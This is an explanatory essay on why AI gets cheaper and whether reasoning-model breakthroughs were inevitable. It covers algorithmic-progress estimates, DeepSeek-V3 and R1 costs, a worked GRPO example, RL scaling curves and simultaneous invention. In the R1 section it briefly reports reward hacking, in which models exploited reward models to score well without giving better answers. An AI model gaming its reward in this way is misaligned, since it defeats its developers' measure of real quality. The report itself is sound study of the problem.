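AI becomes cheaper in three ways. Better hardware lowers the price of an operation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that the performance per dollar of graphics chips used for machine learning doubles about every two years, or grows 41% a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 30% a year. Algorithmic progress, which researchers usually take to include better training data as well as better designs, lowers the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level. More efficient serving lowers the cost of running a finished model. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work.

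### Was DeepSeek-V3 on trend?

Amodei used a cost trend to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was not unusual. He guessed that costs fall about 4x a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so a model of the same quality should by then have cost about 3 to 4 times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about 2x on the scaling curve, meaning that a model only as good as V3 would have needed half their compute. Multiplying 4 by 2, he concluded that a cost one-eighth that of the American models would have been "totally normal".

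If Sonnet cost $30 million, which is within the rough range Anthropic has given, one-eighth of that is $3.8 million, less than the $6 million DeepSeek reported. Amodei therefore called V3 on trend at best. The answer depends on the assumed rate of decline. The table shows the results for different rates, keeping the $30 million starting point, the 9 to 12 months and the factor of 2 for lower quality.

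| Assumed annual fall in cost | Expected saving | Predicted cost of V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68x | 3.0 to 3.4 times | $8.9 to $10.2 million |
| 3x | 4.6 to 6 times | $5.0 to $6.6 million |
| 4x | 5.7 to 8 times | $3.8 to $5.3 million |
| 16x | 16 to 32 times | $0.9 to $1.9 million |

V3 was remarkably cheap by the rate Amodei's team published in 2020, but expensive by the fastest rates researchers have since proposed. The expected cost also depends on the time gap between the models compared. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei compared V3 to American models 7 to 10 months older. At 4x a year, that gap implies a saving of 4.5 to 6.3 times and a cost of $4.7 to $6.7 million, which fits the reported figure better than his own calculation does.

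Outsiders can't check the factor of 2, which is a competitor's judgement. Amodei noted that Sonnet was about 10 times cheaper to use than the original GPT-4, released 15 months earlier. But that compares prices set by sellers, and the question about V3 concerns the cost of training. The calculation also assumes that each company can match the rate observed across the field, which is part of what proponents of the economic view have to prove.

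The $6 million figure leaves out research and experiments. It is also hard to check, because nobody outside DeepSeek can verify how much text the company trained the model on, although anyone can verify the model's size from the released parameters.

A model's cost can fit the trend even if building the model required inventions. Amodei credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations", mostly in engineering efficiency, and singled out two. The first concerned the key-value cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it need not compute them again. The cache takes up a lot of memory in long texts, and DeepSeek's design, multi-head latent attention, compresses it. The second was taking mixture of experts further than others had. This method divides a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few to process each token, so the model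 can have more parameters without a matching increase in compute. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), counts DeepSeek's attention design among the bigger architecture changes that large laboratories had recently adopted, after a period in which they had mostly scaled up models and data.

The trend line therefore shows the results of work like DeepSeek's, which someone still has to do. Amodei claimed that American companies were finding equivalent savings independently. If so, no single invention was essential, but he didn't name any of the American companies' inventions.

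### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss falls about 3x a year. The paper adapts the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which predicts loss from the number of parameters N and training tokens D, so that each parameter and token counts for more over time. It replaces N with N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year, Y₀ a reference year and g the rate of improvement, and adjusts D in the same way with a separate rate. Fitted to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, the formula implies that the compute needed halved about every eight months, for a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times.

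Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) places models on a common capability scale and estimates about 6x a year with its main method. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16x a year. An average weighted by the researcher's own judgement of each line gives about 60x.

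| | Period or stage | Annual fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023, pretraining | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | mostly pretraining | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| The same paper, direct comparison of models | mostly pretraining | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| MIRI, expectation for the following year | all training | 20x | 2x to 200x |

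The ranges all overlap, although some are 95% intervals and MIRI's is an 80% interval. The central figures differ partly because of what each study covers. The data of Ho and colleagues end before reasoning models existed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to using roughly 10 times as much compute on some mathematics and science tests. A study of later models includes some of this gain.

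MIRI's approach also measures only how much a developer saves by repeating a result that somebody has already achieved. Such a developer can use distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate an existing "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. If a researcher counts only the student's compute, distillation looks like a more than thirtyfold improvement in efficiency, although somebody had to train the teacher first. In the Epoch AI post, Ho adds that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper without opening up higher ones. A fast catch-up rate is therefore good evidence that followers can reproduce a capability cheaply, but poor evidence of what it costs to reach that capability first.

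Estimates based on only a few models are noisy. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Treated as a monthly rate, that fivefold reduction would compound to a factor of 244 million a year. Estimates also depend on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an earlier image recognition study that found a 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model. If the target had been easier, early models could have reached it just by using more compute, and better methods would have seemed less important.

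Statistical models avoid some of this noise but require stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any date, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as 9 times slower. Ho's best guess for all stages of training combined is about 10x a year, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x.

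The 3x of Ho and colleagues, Amodei's 4x and a 3x estimate derived from the prices of finished models roughly agree, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that these figures measure different things. A reduction in pretraining compute need not reduce the cost of running a model by the same factor, so the agreement may be partly luck. The evidence shows that the compute needed for a known result has been falling fast, probably severalfold a year. It is not precise enough for a calculation like the one for V3, where the answer depends on whether the rate is 3x or 16x.

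### Where the gains came from

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart. If methods had become 10x more efficient each year, they would have improved about a million-fold in that time. In the Epoch AI post, Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs look fairly similar. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the total gain from the individual improvements behind it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

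The study began with ablations, experiments in which a researcher replaces one component of a model with an older version and measures how much more compute the model then needs to perform as well. The model was a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. Each layer of a Transformer includes normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Moving this step earlier in the layer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44. A newer activation function, the formula that transforms each signal inside the network, reduced it by 1.17. Changing the schedule for the size of the parameter adjustments made less than 5% difference.

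The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual results gives a predicted 21.7-fold efficiency gain for the modern Transformer over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. One explanation is that modern components suit one another, so an old component reduces efficiency more in a modern design than it did in older designs. A developer who measures improvements one at a time and multiplies the results will tend to overestimate their combined effect. Even after adding published estimates for changes they did not test, such as mixtures of experts and better data, Gundlach and colleagues could explain only about a 76-fold gain at this small scale.

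They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can access any earlier token directly. The reducible part of the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for Transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is compute. Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's advantage, measured as how many times more compute an LSTM needs to reach the same loss, grows with scale. It grows roughly as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28, so each tenfold increase in that compute nearly doubles it. The advantage was 7.9 times at a loss that small models reach and 29 times at a lower one. Extrapolation puts it at about 77 times for 2017 compute budgets and 352 times for those of 2023.

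Replacing the 2020 advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text with that of Hoffmann and colleagues also helped more at large scale, with a gain of 3.7 times at 2023 budgets. Everything else in the reconstruction contributed about 2.6 times. Multiplied together with the Transformer's gain, these come to about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, which is needed to compare gains that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed total, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%.

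If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from two old ones that help more as budgets rise. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency appears to rise 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. Like an experience curve, a measured trend could thus continue for years without anyone inventing anything, as long as compute kept growing, and it would fade if that growth stopped.

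A small team also gains less from the field's progress than a large one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with a tiny compute budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic progress over the decade was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would give. A team without much compute may also fail to recognise a good idea, because some methods show their advantage only in large runs.

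But the experiments were very small. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and Chinchilla was more than 2,000 times larger than the biggest of them. The final runs took three days on eight chips. The LSTM results stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the team extrapolated them to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% either way moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves stay fixed at the smallest scale. The two large changes still account for most of the gain in each case. The team ran no experiments on data, and the study ends in 2023, before reasoning models.

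Data may be the largest omission. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying these gives a 44-fold gain, but the newest data and recipe together were only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, a gain of 1.57x a year over six years. Patel and Han warn that small models benefit most from carefully filtered text, and that most of the collections they tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, which nobody can keep refining forever. They also think better recipes mattered mainly by making very large runs possible, a benefit their comparison cannot measure.

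Neither explanation settles the matter. In the Epoch AI post, Ho calls the long extrapolation from LSTMs heroic and points out that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. The data explanation fits the economic view better, because many competent teams can clean data in parallel, and steady spending should bring fairly steady results. But the Transformer was a single design that one group at Google published in 2017, and if progress depends on designs of that importance, the smooth trend line hides long waits and large jumps. Other teams might have found something equivalent soon afterwards, but the cost data don't show whether they would have.

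### What users pay

Developers usually charge for model access by the token. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in June 2020, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 in February 2025, a 600-fold fall according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). That is just under 4x a year, and the newer model was also much better. But prices can fall without costs falling. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) attributes the decline partly to better designs and chips and partly to a price war, in which providers with spare capacity sold below the cost of serving their customers. Prices can stay below cost only while investors cover the losses.

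Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token to get the cost of completing the test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5 to 10x a year among the models that offered the best value. They then looked only at open-weight models, which any company with suitable chips can run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed the remaining fall of about 3x a year to algorithmic progress. The rate varied widely with the level of performance. On difficult science questions, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31x a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7x.

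In the same period, the cost of running the best available models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and wrote far more before answering. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the measured progress with higher spending per test. A team can therefore match last year's results for less money, but setting a new record requires spending more each year.

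*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a more recent study, finds a much slower decline. Zhu matched 21,024 list prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores and estimated that the price of a token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7x, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average model on sale did not get cheaper, but buyers gained because new models offered more capability at similar prices. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek's R1 and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. From January to July 2026, the constant-capability price showed no clear movement.

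Part of the gap between 1.7x and 5 to 10x arises because Zhu averages over the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the models that offer the most capability for their price. This can't explain the whole gap, because when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price still fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level. The studies also cover different periods, and the capability scale is uncertain. Leaving out six benchmarks that showed signs of having leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it lowered the central estimates of the price decline to about 30% a year.

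The price per token is also an incomplete measure. If a model costs half as much per token but generates four times as many tokens to finish a job, the job costs twice as much. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13x a year, faster than that of any other transformative technology. Zhu explains that this estimate covers the cost of completing tasks since 2023 by the cheapest route to each level of performance. Zhu's own figures per task are too uncertain to confirm or refute it: one series rises 31% a year on a logarithmic scale, another falls 48%, and both margins of error include no change. The token counts behind these figures cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's frontier, and they come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 that Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The estimates that show a rapid fall per task assume a buyer who always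 switches to the cheapest option, and no one has measured what a typical customer pays for a finished job.

Customers also keep moving to harder tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that new, harder tasks often cost more to run because they need more steps, but that the cost of any fixed capability then falls fast. Redwood Research likewise attributes rising costs per task to longer tasks, and estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as human labour on tasks at their 50% time horizon. Since the models fail half of those tasks, a customer also has to pay someone to find the failures and redo the work.

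## Whether reinforcement learning was the obvious next step

Falling costs make it easier to repeat a known result. On the economic view, any team with a good base model will also find out what to scale instead when enlarging pretraining stops being the best use of money. Reasoning models are the main recent test of this claim. At least five developers released one between September 2024 and January 2025.

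### Learning from answers a program can check

DeepSeek's method is the best documented. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an algorithm named group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if the final number matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't.
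3. The program calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards vary).
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The third step, as a formula, is

advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

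Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model writes four answers, only one of them right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 428 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The right answer gets a large advantage because success was rare. If three of the four had been right, each would have received only +0.58, and the wrong answer −1.73. The advantage applies to every token in an answer, including false starts, so one group is weak evidence about which steps helped. Separating useful habits from accidental ones takes millions of answers.

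DeepSeek also limited the fourth step in two ways. Its formula gives no extra credit for changing a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one update, and it subtracts a penalty as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

If every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, all the rewards equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This is why the base model matters. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time will produce at least one right answer in a group of 16 only 1.6% of the time, so nearly all the compute is wasted. At a success rate of 1% the figure is 15%, and at 15.6%, where DeepSeek's model started on one mathematics exam, it is 93%. These numbers are illustrative, since real problems vary in difficulty, but they show how the same method could fail on one generation of models and succeed on the next.

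### From o1-preview to R1

The idea of training a model on its own successful reasoning was at least two years old when OpenAI released o1-preview.

| Date | Developer | Publication or release |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Stanford and Google researchers | STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning and then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | A study of process supervision, in which people grade each step of a solution |
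| February 2024 | DeepSeek | GRPO, applied to a small mathematics model |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek | Preview of R1-Lite |
| November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview |
| December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 and R1-Zero |
| January 2025 | Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 |

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview, took its headline evidence from AIME, a difficult 15-question exam for American high school students. The earlier model GPT-4o got 9.3% of the 2024 questions right on a single attempt, and the full version of o1 got 74.4%. o1's accuracy rose smoothly both with more compute for reinforcement learning and with more time to think.

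To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied RL directly to V3-Base, the pretrained model underneath V3, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in all. During training, the model's answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

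| Model | AIME 2024, single attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% |
| o1, as announced in September 2024 | 74.4% |
| o1, December 2024 version | 79.2% |
| R1-Zero before RL | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero after RL | 77.9% |
| R1 | 79.8% |

On AIME 2024, the gap between R1 and the later o1 is much less than one question. The exam took place before V3-Base's training data end in July 2024, so the base model could have seen the problems. DeepSeek removed text that overlapped with test questions but concedes that this method misses paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national olympiad is a better check because it took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it and R1 scored 78.8%, against 43.2% for the ordinary version of V3, so memorising the questions cannot explain most of the improvement.

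R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it on a few thousand readable examples. The resulting model at first scored 59.0% on AIME, lower than R1-Zero. DeepSeek then alternated RL with training on about 800,000 selected answers. It used reward models, neural networks that predict what people would prefer, only in the last 400 steps. Longer use led to reward hacking, in which the model found ways to score well without giving better answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in a later addition on R1, similarly explains the order of the stages by saying that preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the reasoning robust.

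DeepSeek gave the cost of this work in a revised version of the paper, which Nature published in September 2025. R1-Zero took 101,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, R1 another 41,000, and the preparation of training examples 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total comes to $294,000, about 5% of the reported cost of training V3. This figure excludes the cost of V3 and of trial runs with a smaller model. *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* includes an estimate by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who put the full cost of getting from V3 to R1 in the low millions of dollars, possibly as high as $10 million.

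### The case that it was coming anyway

Four companies followed OpenAI within about four months, and the two with the fullest reports used simple methods. Moonshot, a Beijing company, reported 77.5% on AIME for Kimi k1.5, also without tree search or step-by-step grading. Moonshot and Alibaba both named reinforcement learning, the common ingredient, in their titles. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) cites *Scaling Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* for Kimi k1.5 and *Embracing the Power of Reinforcement Learning* for Alibaba's finished QwQ-32B, from March 2025.

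DeepSeek's method did not depend on rare ingredients. It used about 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, most of them from exams, competitions and public websites. DeepSeek concluded that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute mattered more than large amounts of human annotation. GRPO was not essential either. In DeepSeek's comparison, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm from 2017, nearly matched it on a set of competition problems after careful tuning. PPO took more computing resources, and it needs a second large network to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out.

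Many laboratories had also been interested in combining RL with language models. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, had made RL famous, and Sequoia Capital, in *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, described the combination as "a holy grail for many leading AI labs". Amodei said Anthropic was among the companies that had found large gains from RL in 2024. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks said in *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* that almost every leading laboratory probably had a model at o1's level internally by January 2025. A company might have held back such a model to polish it or to wait for cheaper compute, and Anthropic might have done so because it was short of servers.

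These claims would be strong evidence if they came with dates. If a laboratory had a working reasoning model in August 2024, the month before o1's preview release, that would show that the field didn't need o1, while having one only by December would show just that the laboratory could follow. Neither Amodei nor Hendrycks gave a date that settles this.

The strongest part of the case is that base models had improved. When DeepSeek first used GRPO in February 2024, on a model with 7 billion parameters, the score on a set of competition problems rose only from 46.8% to 51.7%. Less than a year later, RL added 62 points on AIME to V3-Base, a far larger model whose pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says this data helped the model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. If the better base model was the main difference, the method became useful once pretraining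 had gone far enough, and several teams would have reached that point at around the same time. But DeepSeek had also changed the rewards and allowed much longer answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the base model.

### What the followers already knew

Every follower released its model after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. Competitors learned from the o1-preview announcement that large-scale RL on written reasoning was worth the money, that more of it kept helping, and roughly how good the result could be. A team deciding whether to use scarce chips on an uncertain method could now compare its results with a known target.

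OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage, and did not publish its algorithm. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, noted in *OpenAI o1 Results* that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the generated reasoning used in training. Outside researchers considered four quite different explanations of how o1 worked: guessing and checking, rewards for individual steps, AlphaGo-style search, and practice in correcting mistakes. The first is closest to what DeepSeek did, but readers of OpenAI's announcement could not have known that it would be enough.

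Some of the best public evidence even favoured a more complicated method, grading each step of a solution. OpenAI's 2023 study found that this worked considerably better than grading only the final answer. The study used the grades to choose among finished solutions, not for RL, so R1 doesn't contradict it. But a team planning its next project could reasonably have invested in step-by-step grading. DeepSeek decided against neural reward models for reasoning, whether they graded steps or results, because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. Tree search, in which a program explores many possible continuations of a solution, was another serious candidate. Two months before o1-preview, Google DeepMind had combined RL with search over formal proofs to reach silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

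A team could also have tried reinforcement learning and given up on it. In DeepSeek's comparison, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at 0.95, the default in most open-source software, and caught up only after DeepSeek raised it to 1.0. A team that tested PPO only at the default could have concluded that RL had little to offer.

*China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* asks why, if adding reasoning to a good model is easy, nobody did it sooner. Rumours of OpenAI's project, under the names Q* and Strawberry, had circulated long before its release, and Google, Meta, xAI and others had good reason to want the same thing. Hendrycks answered that OpenAI's proof of concept did "most of the heavy lifting". In his view, replication takes a few months once a team has the idea and knows which dead ends to avoid, such as Monte Carlo tree search, and this knowledge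 probably spread through conversations in San Francisco. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likewise contrasted copying something known to work with attempting something new and risky. The contrast fits the dates, although he had an obvious interest in drawing it.

There is a separate dispute over whether DeepSeek copied more than the general idea. According to an unsubstantiated rumour, the company obtained o1's hidden reasoning and trained on it. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but says it did not add them deliberately. Those pages could have improved the base model, but if the data end in July 2024, as DeepSeek states, they could not have included o1's reasoning, because o1-preview came out that September. R1-Zero also learned from rewards rather than worked solutions. Outsiders have to trust DeepSeek's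 account of its data, but its algorithm, GRPO, also works for other teams, since researchers at Meta and several universities later used a close relative of it as the starting point for their own experiments.

DeepSeek had probably chosen its direction before o1. Hendrycks pointed to its 2024 papers as evidence, and GRPO predates o1-preview by seven months. The preview of R1-Lite appeared about ten weeks after o1-preview, which leaves little time to start from nothing. The essay's writer guessed that serious work on R1 began only after OpenAI's announcement. Both could be true if DeepSeek already had the method and a small team working on it, then gave the project far more chips once OpenAI had shown what the approach could achieve. DeepSeek's paper credits two researchers, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with demonstrating that rewards for final answers alone lead to long written reasoning, but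 it does not date their experiment. That date would be better evidence of whether DeepSeek worked independently than anything now public.

### Whether RL scales predictably

A developer who considered RL the obvious next step would still have wanted an estimate of the return, like OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. More than a year after o1-preview, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, wrote that the methodology of scaling RL was still "more art than science". They spent over 400,000 hours of chip time looking for a formula and settled on an S-shaped curve:

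R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Early results can be misleading because recipes can have different ceilings. Suppose two recipes both start at 20%, with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its midpoint after 2,000 hours. The second has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its midpoint after 500 hours. After 2,000 hours the second recipe leads, 44% to 40%. After 8,000 hours the first leads, 52% to 48%, and the gap keeps widening. A team that could only do the shorter runs would pick the wrong recipe unless it fitted the curve.

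Khatri and colleagues compared published recipes, including those of DeepSeek, Mistral and MiniMax, and found that some had higher ceilings than others. Apparently minor details could have a large effect. For example, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some other design choices made training unstable after about 4,000 hours. The best recipe combined existing techniques, which supports the economic view, but finding the combination took a lot of compute.

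With that recipe, the researchers could predict the results of longer training. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest. For a larger model, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 hours and predicted the result at 45,000. Each forecast extended two or three times as far as the data it was based on, which came from the same run. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extended much further and was based on separate, far smaller models. A developer can use RL forecasts of this type to decide whether to continue a run, but they would not have helped anyone decide in 2023 whether to try RL at all.

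Later work has not extended the range by much. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. In mathematics, they gave reliable predictions up to about twice the compute used in the fitted data, but they were less reliable in programming and planning, where training was noisier. The S-shaped curve flattens near its ceiling only at more compute than most experiments use, so it is often impossible to tell from the data whether a ceiling is near.

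The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same trend less hopefully. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argues that RL mostly helps by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, and that it is an expensive way to improve them. From OpenAI's charts, he estimates that 100 times more RL compute raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, and that four tenfold increases in all took OpenAI's models from about 26% to 88% by the time of o3, o1's successor. His rule of thumb is that going from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times more RL compute. In a later preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he adds that a developer can typically get the same gain by using 100 times more compute when running the model.

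According to Khatri and colleagues, the RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. Scaling it up about 27 times would therefore take as much compute as pretraining, and scaling it up 10,000 times would take 375 times as much. Ord argues that the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 came from scaling up RL from almost nothing, and that most later gains will have to come from letting models think for longer, which raises the cost of every use.

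Ord's evidence is narrow because it comes from one company's charts and versions of one exam, and better training recipes or new kinds of tasks can change the rate. The slowdown he expected is not visible in Epoch's index of general capability, although the index combines the effects of RL with those of everything else developers have improved. But Ord and Amodei agree that RL was unusually cheap in 2024 because so few people had spent anything on it. How quickly other teams followed is therefore a poor guide to how quickly they would match a more mature form of scaling.

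### What someone could have foreseen in August 2024

Just before o1-preview came out, a well-informed observer could have predicted that RL on checkable problems would eventually improve language models a great deal. The basic idea had been public since 2022, several laboratories wanted to combine RL with language models, and the best base models solved hard problems often enough to give RL correct solutions to reward. Predicting which version would succeed would have been much harder. Step-by-step grading and tree search had both produced good results, while the simplest option had raised DeepSeek's scores by only five points that February.

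The timing was even harder to predict. It depended on how good base models had become, on technical settings that could make a working method appear to fail, and on whether someone would pay for large runs before anyone could reliably predict the return. OpenAI had worked on the problem for years before it had something to release. The record supports the claim that several teams with good base models can reproduce a new form of scaling within about four months of learning that it works, at least while it is still cheap. It does not support the stronger premise that any such team would find the next form itself. Some of these teams were already working on RL and might well have succeeded independently, but there is no public evidence that another laboratory had a comparable model before September 2024.

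## What simultaneous inventions show

A defender of the economic view can still argue that another laboratory was probably close behind OpenAI in 2024, because inventors have usually had close rivals. Sociologists call it multiple discovery when two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery or invention. Barnett and colleagues offer this pattern as the main evidence for their claim that technologies arrive soon after their prerequisites.

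William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic collection of simultaneous inventions in 1922, listing 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* In a passage quoted by Kelly (2010) in *What Technology Wants*, they name six men who each claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway, and ask whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, they held that inventions don't depend on any single inventor but can't be known in advance.

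In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries that more than one person makes independently. On this view, the discoveries made only once, which he called singletons, are the ones that need explaining. One of his better arguments, described in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is that the scientist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished and other people later made them without knowing of his work. Merton also pointed to scientists' anxiety about being first. As John Hedley Brooke explains the argument, researchers rush to publish because they expect rivals to make the same discovery, so a singleton is often a discovery that others would have made if the first publication hadn't preempted them.

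Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's 1961 claim but not the limits he put on it in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He wrote that "inevitability" holds only under conditions that researchers had barely identified. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If funders supported only one or two groups, he warned, a discovery might be far from inevitable within a given period. He also thought that replacing a genius could take a considerable number of less talented scientists. By this reasoning, whether an AI developer is replaceable depends on how many others are attempting the same thing.

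### Aluminium, jets and telephones

Mechanize's best example is the Hall–Héroult process, the standard way of making aluminium. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, and separated out the metal with an electric current. Neither knew of the other's work, but they shared an opportunity, because the process needs a great deal of electricity and practical industrial generators were fairly new. Barnett and colleagues would predict that a shared opportunity like this leads to independent inventions.

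The jet engine is a little less clear as a case of independent invention. According to Barnett and colleagues, Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran his engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain that April. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) gives 1938 and 1939 instead, but it too treats the two engines as independent. However, Whittle had applied for a patent in 1930, and it became public several years before von Ohain's engine ran. Von Ohain had his own design, but the evidence that he worked independently is partly his own account of what he had read.

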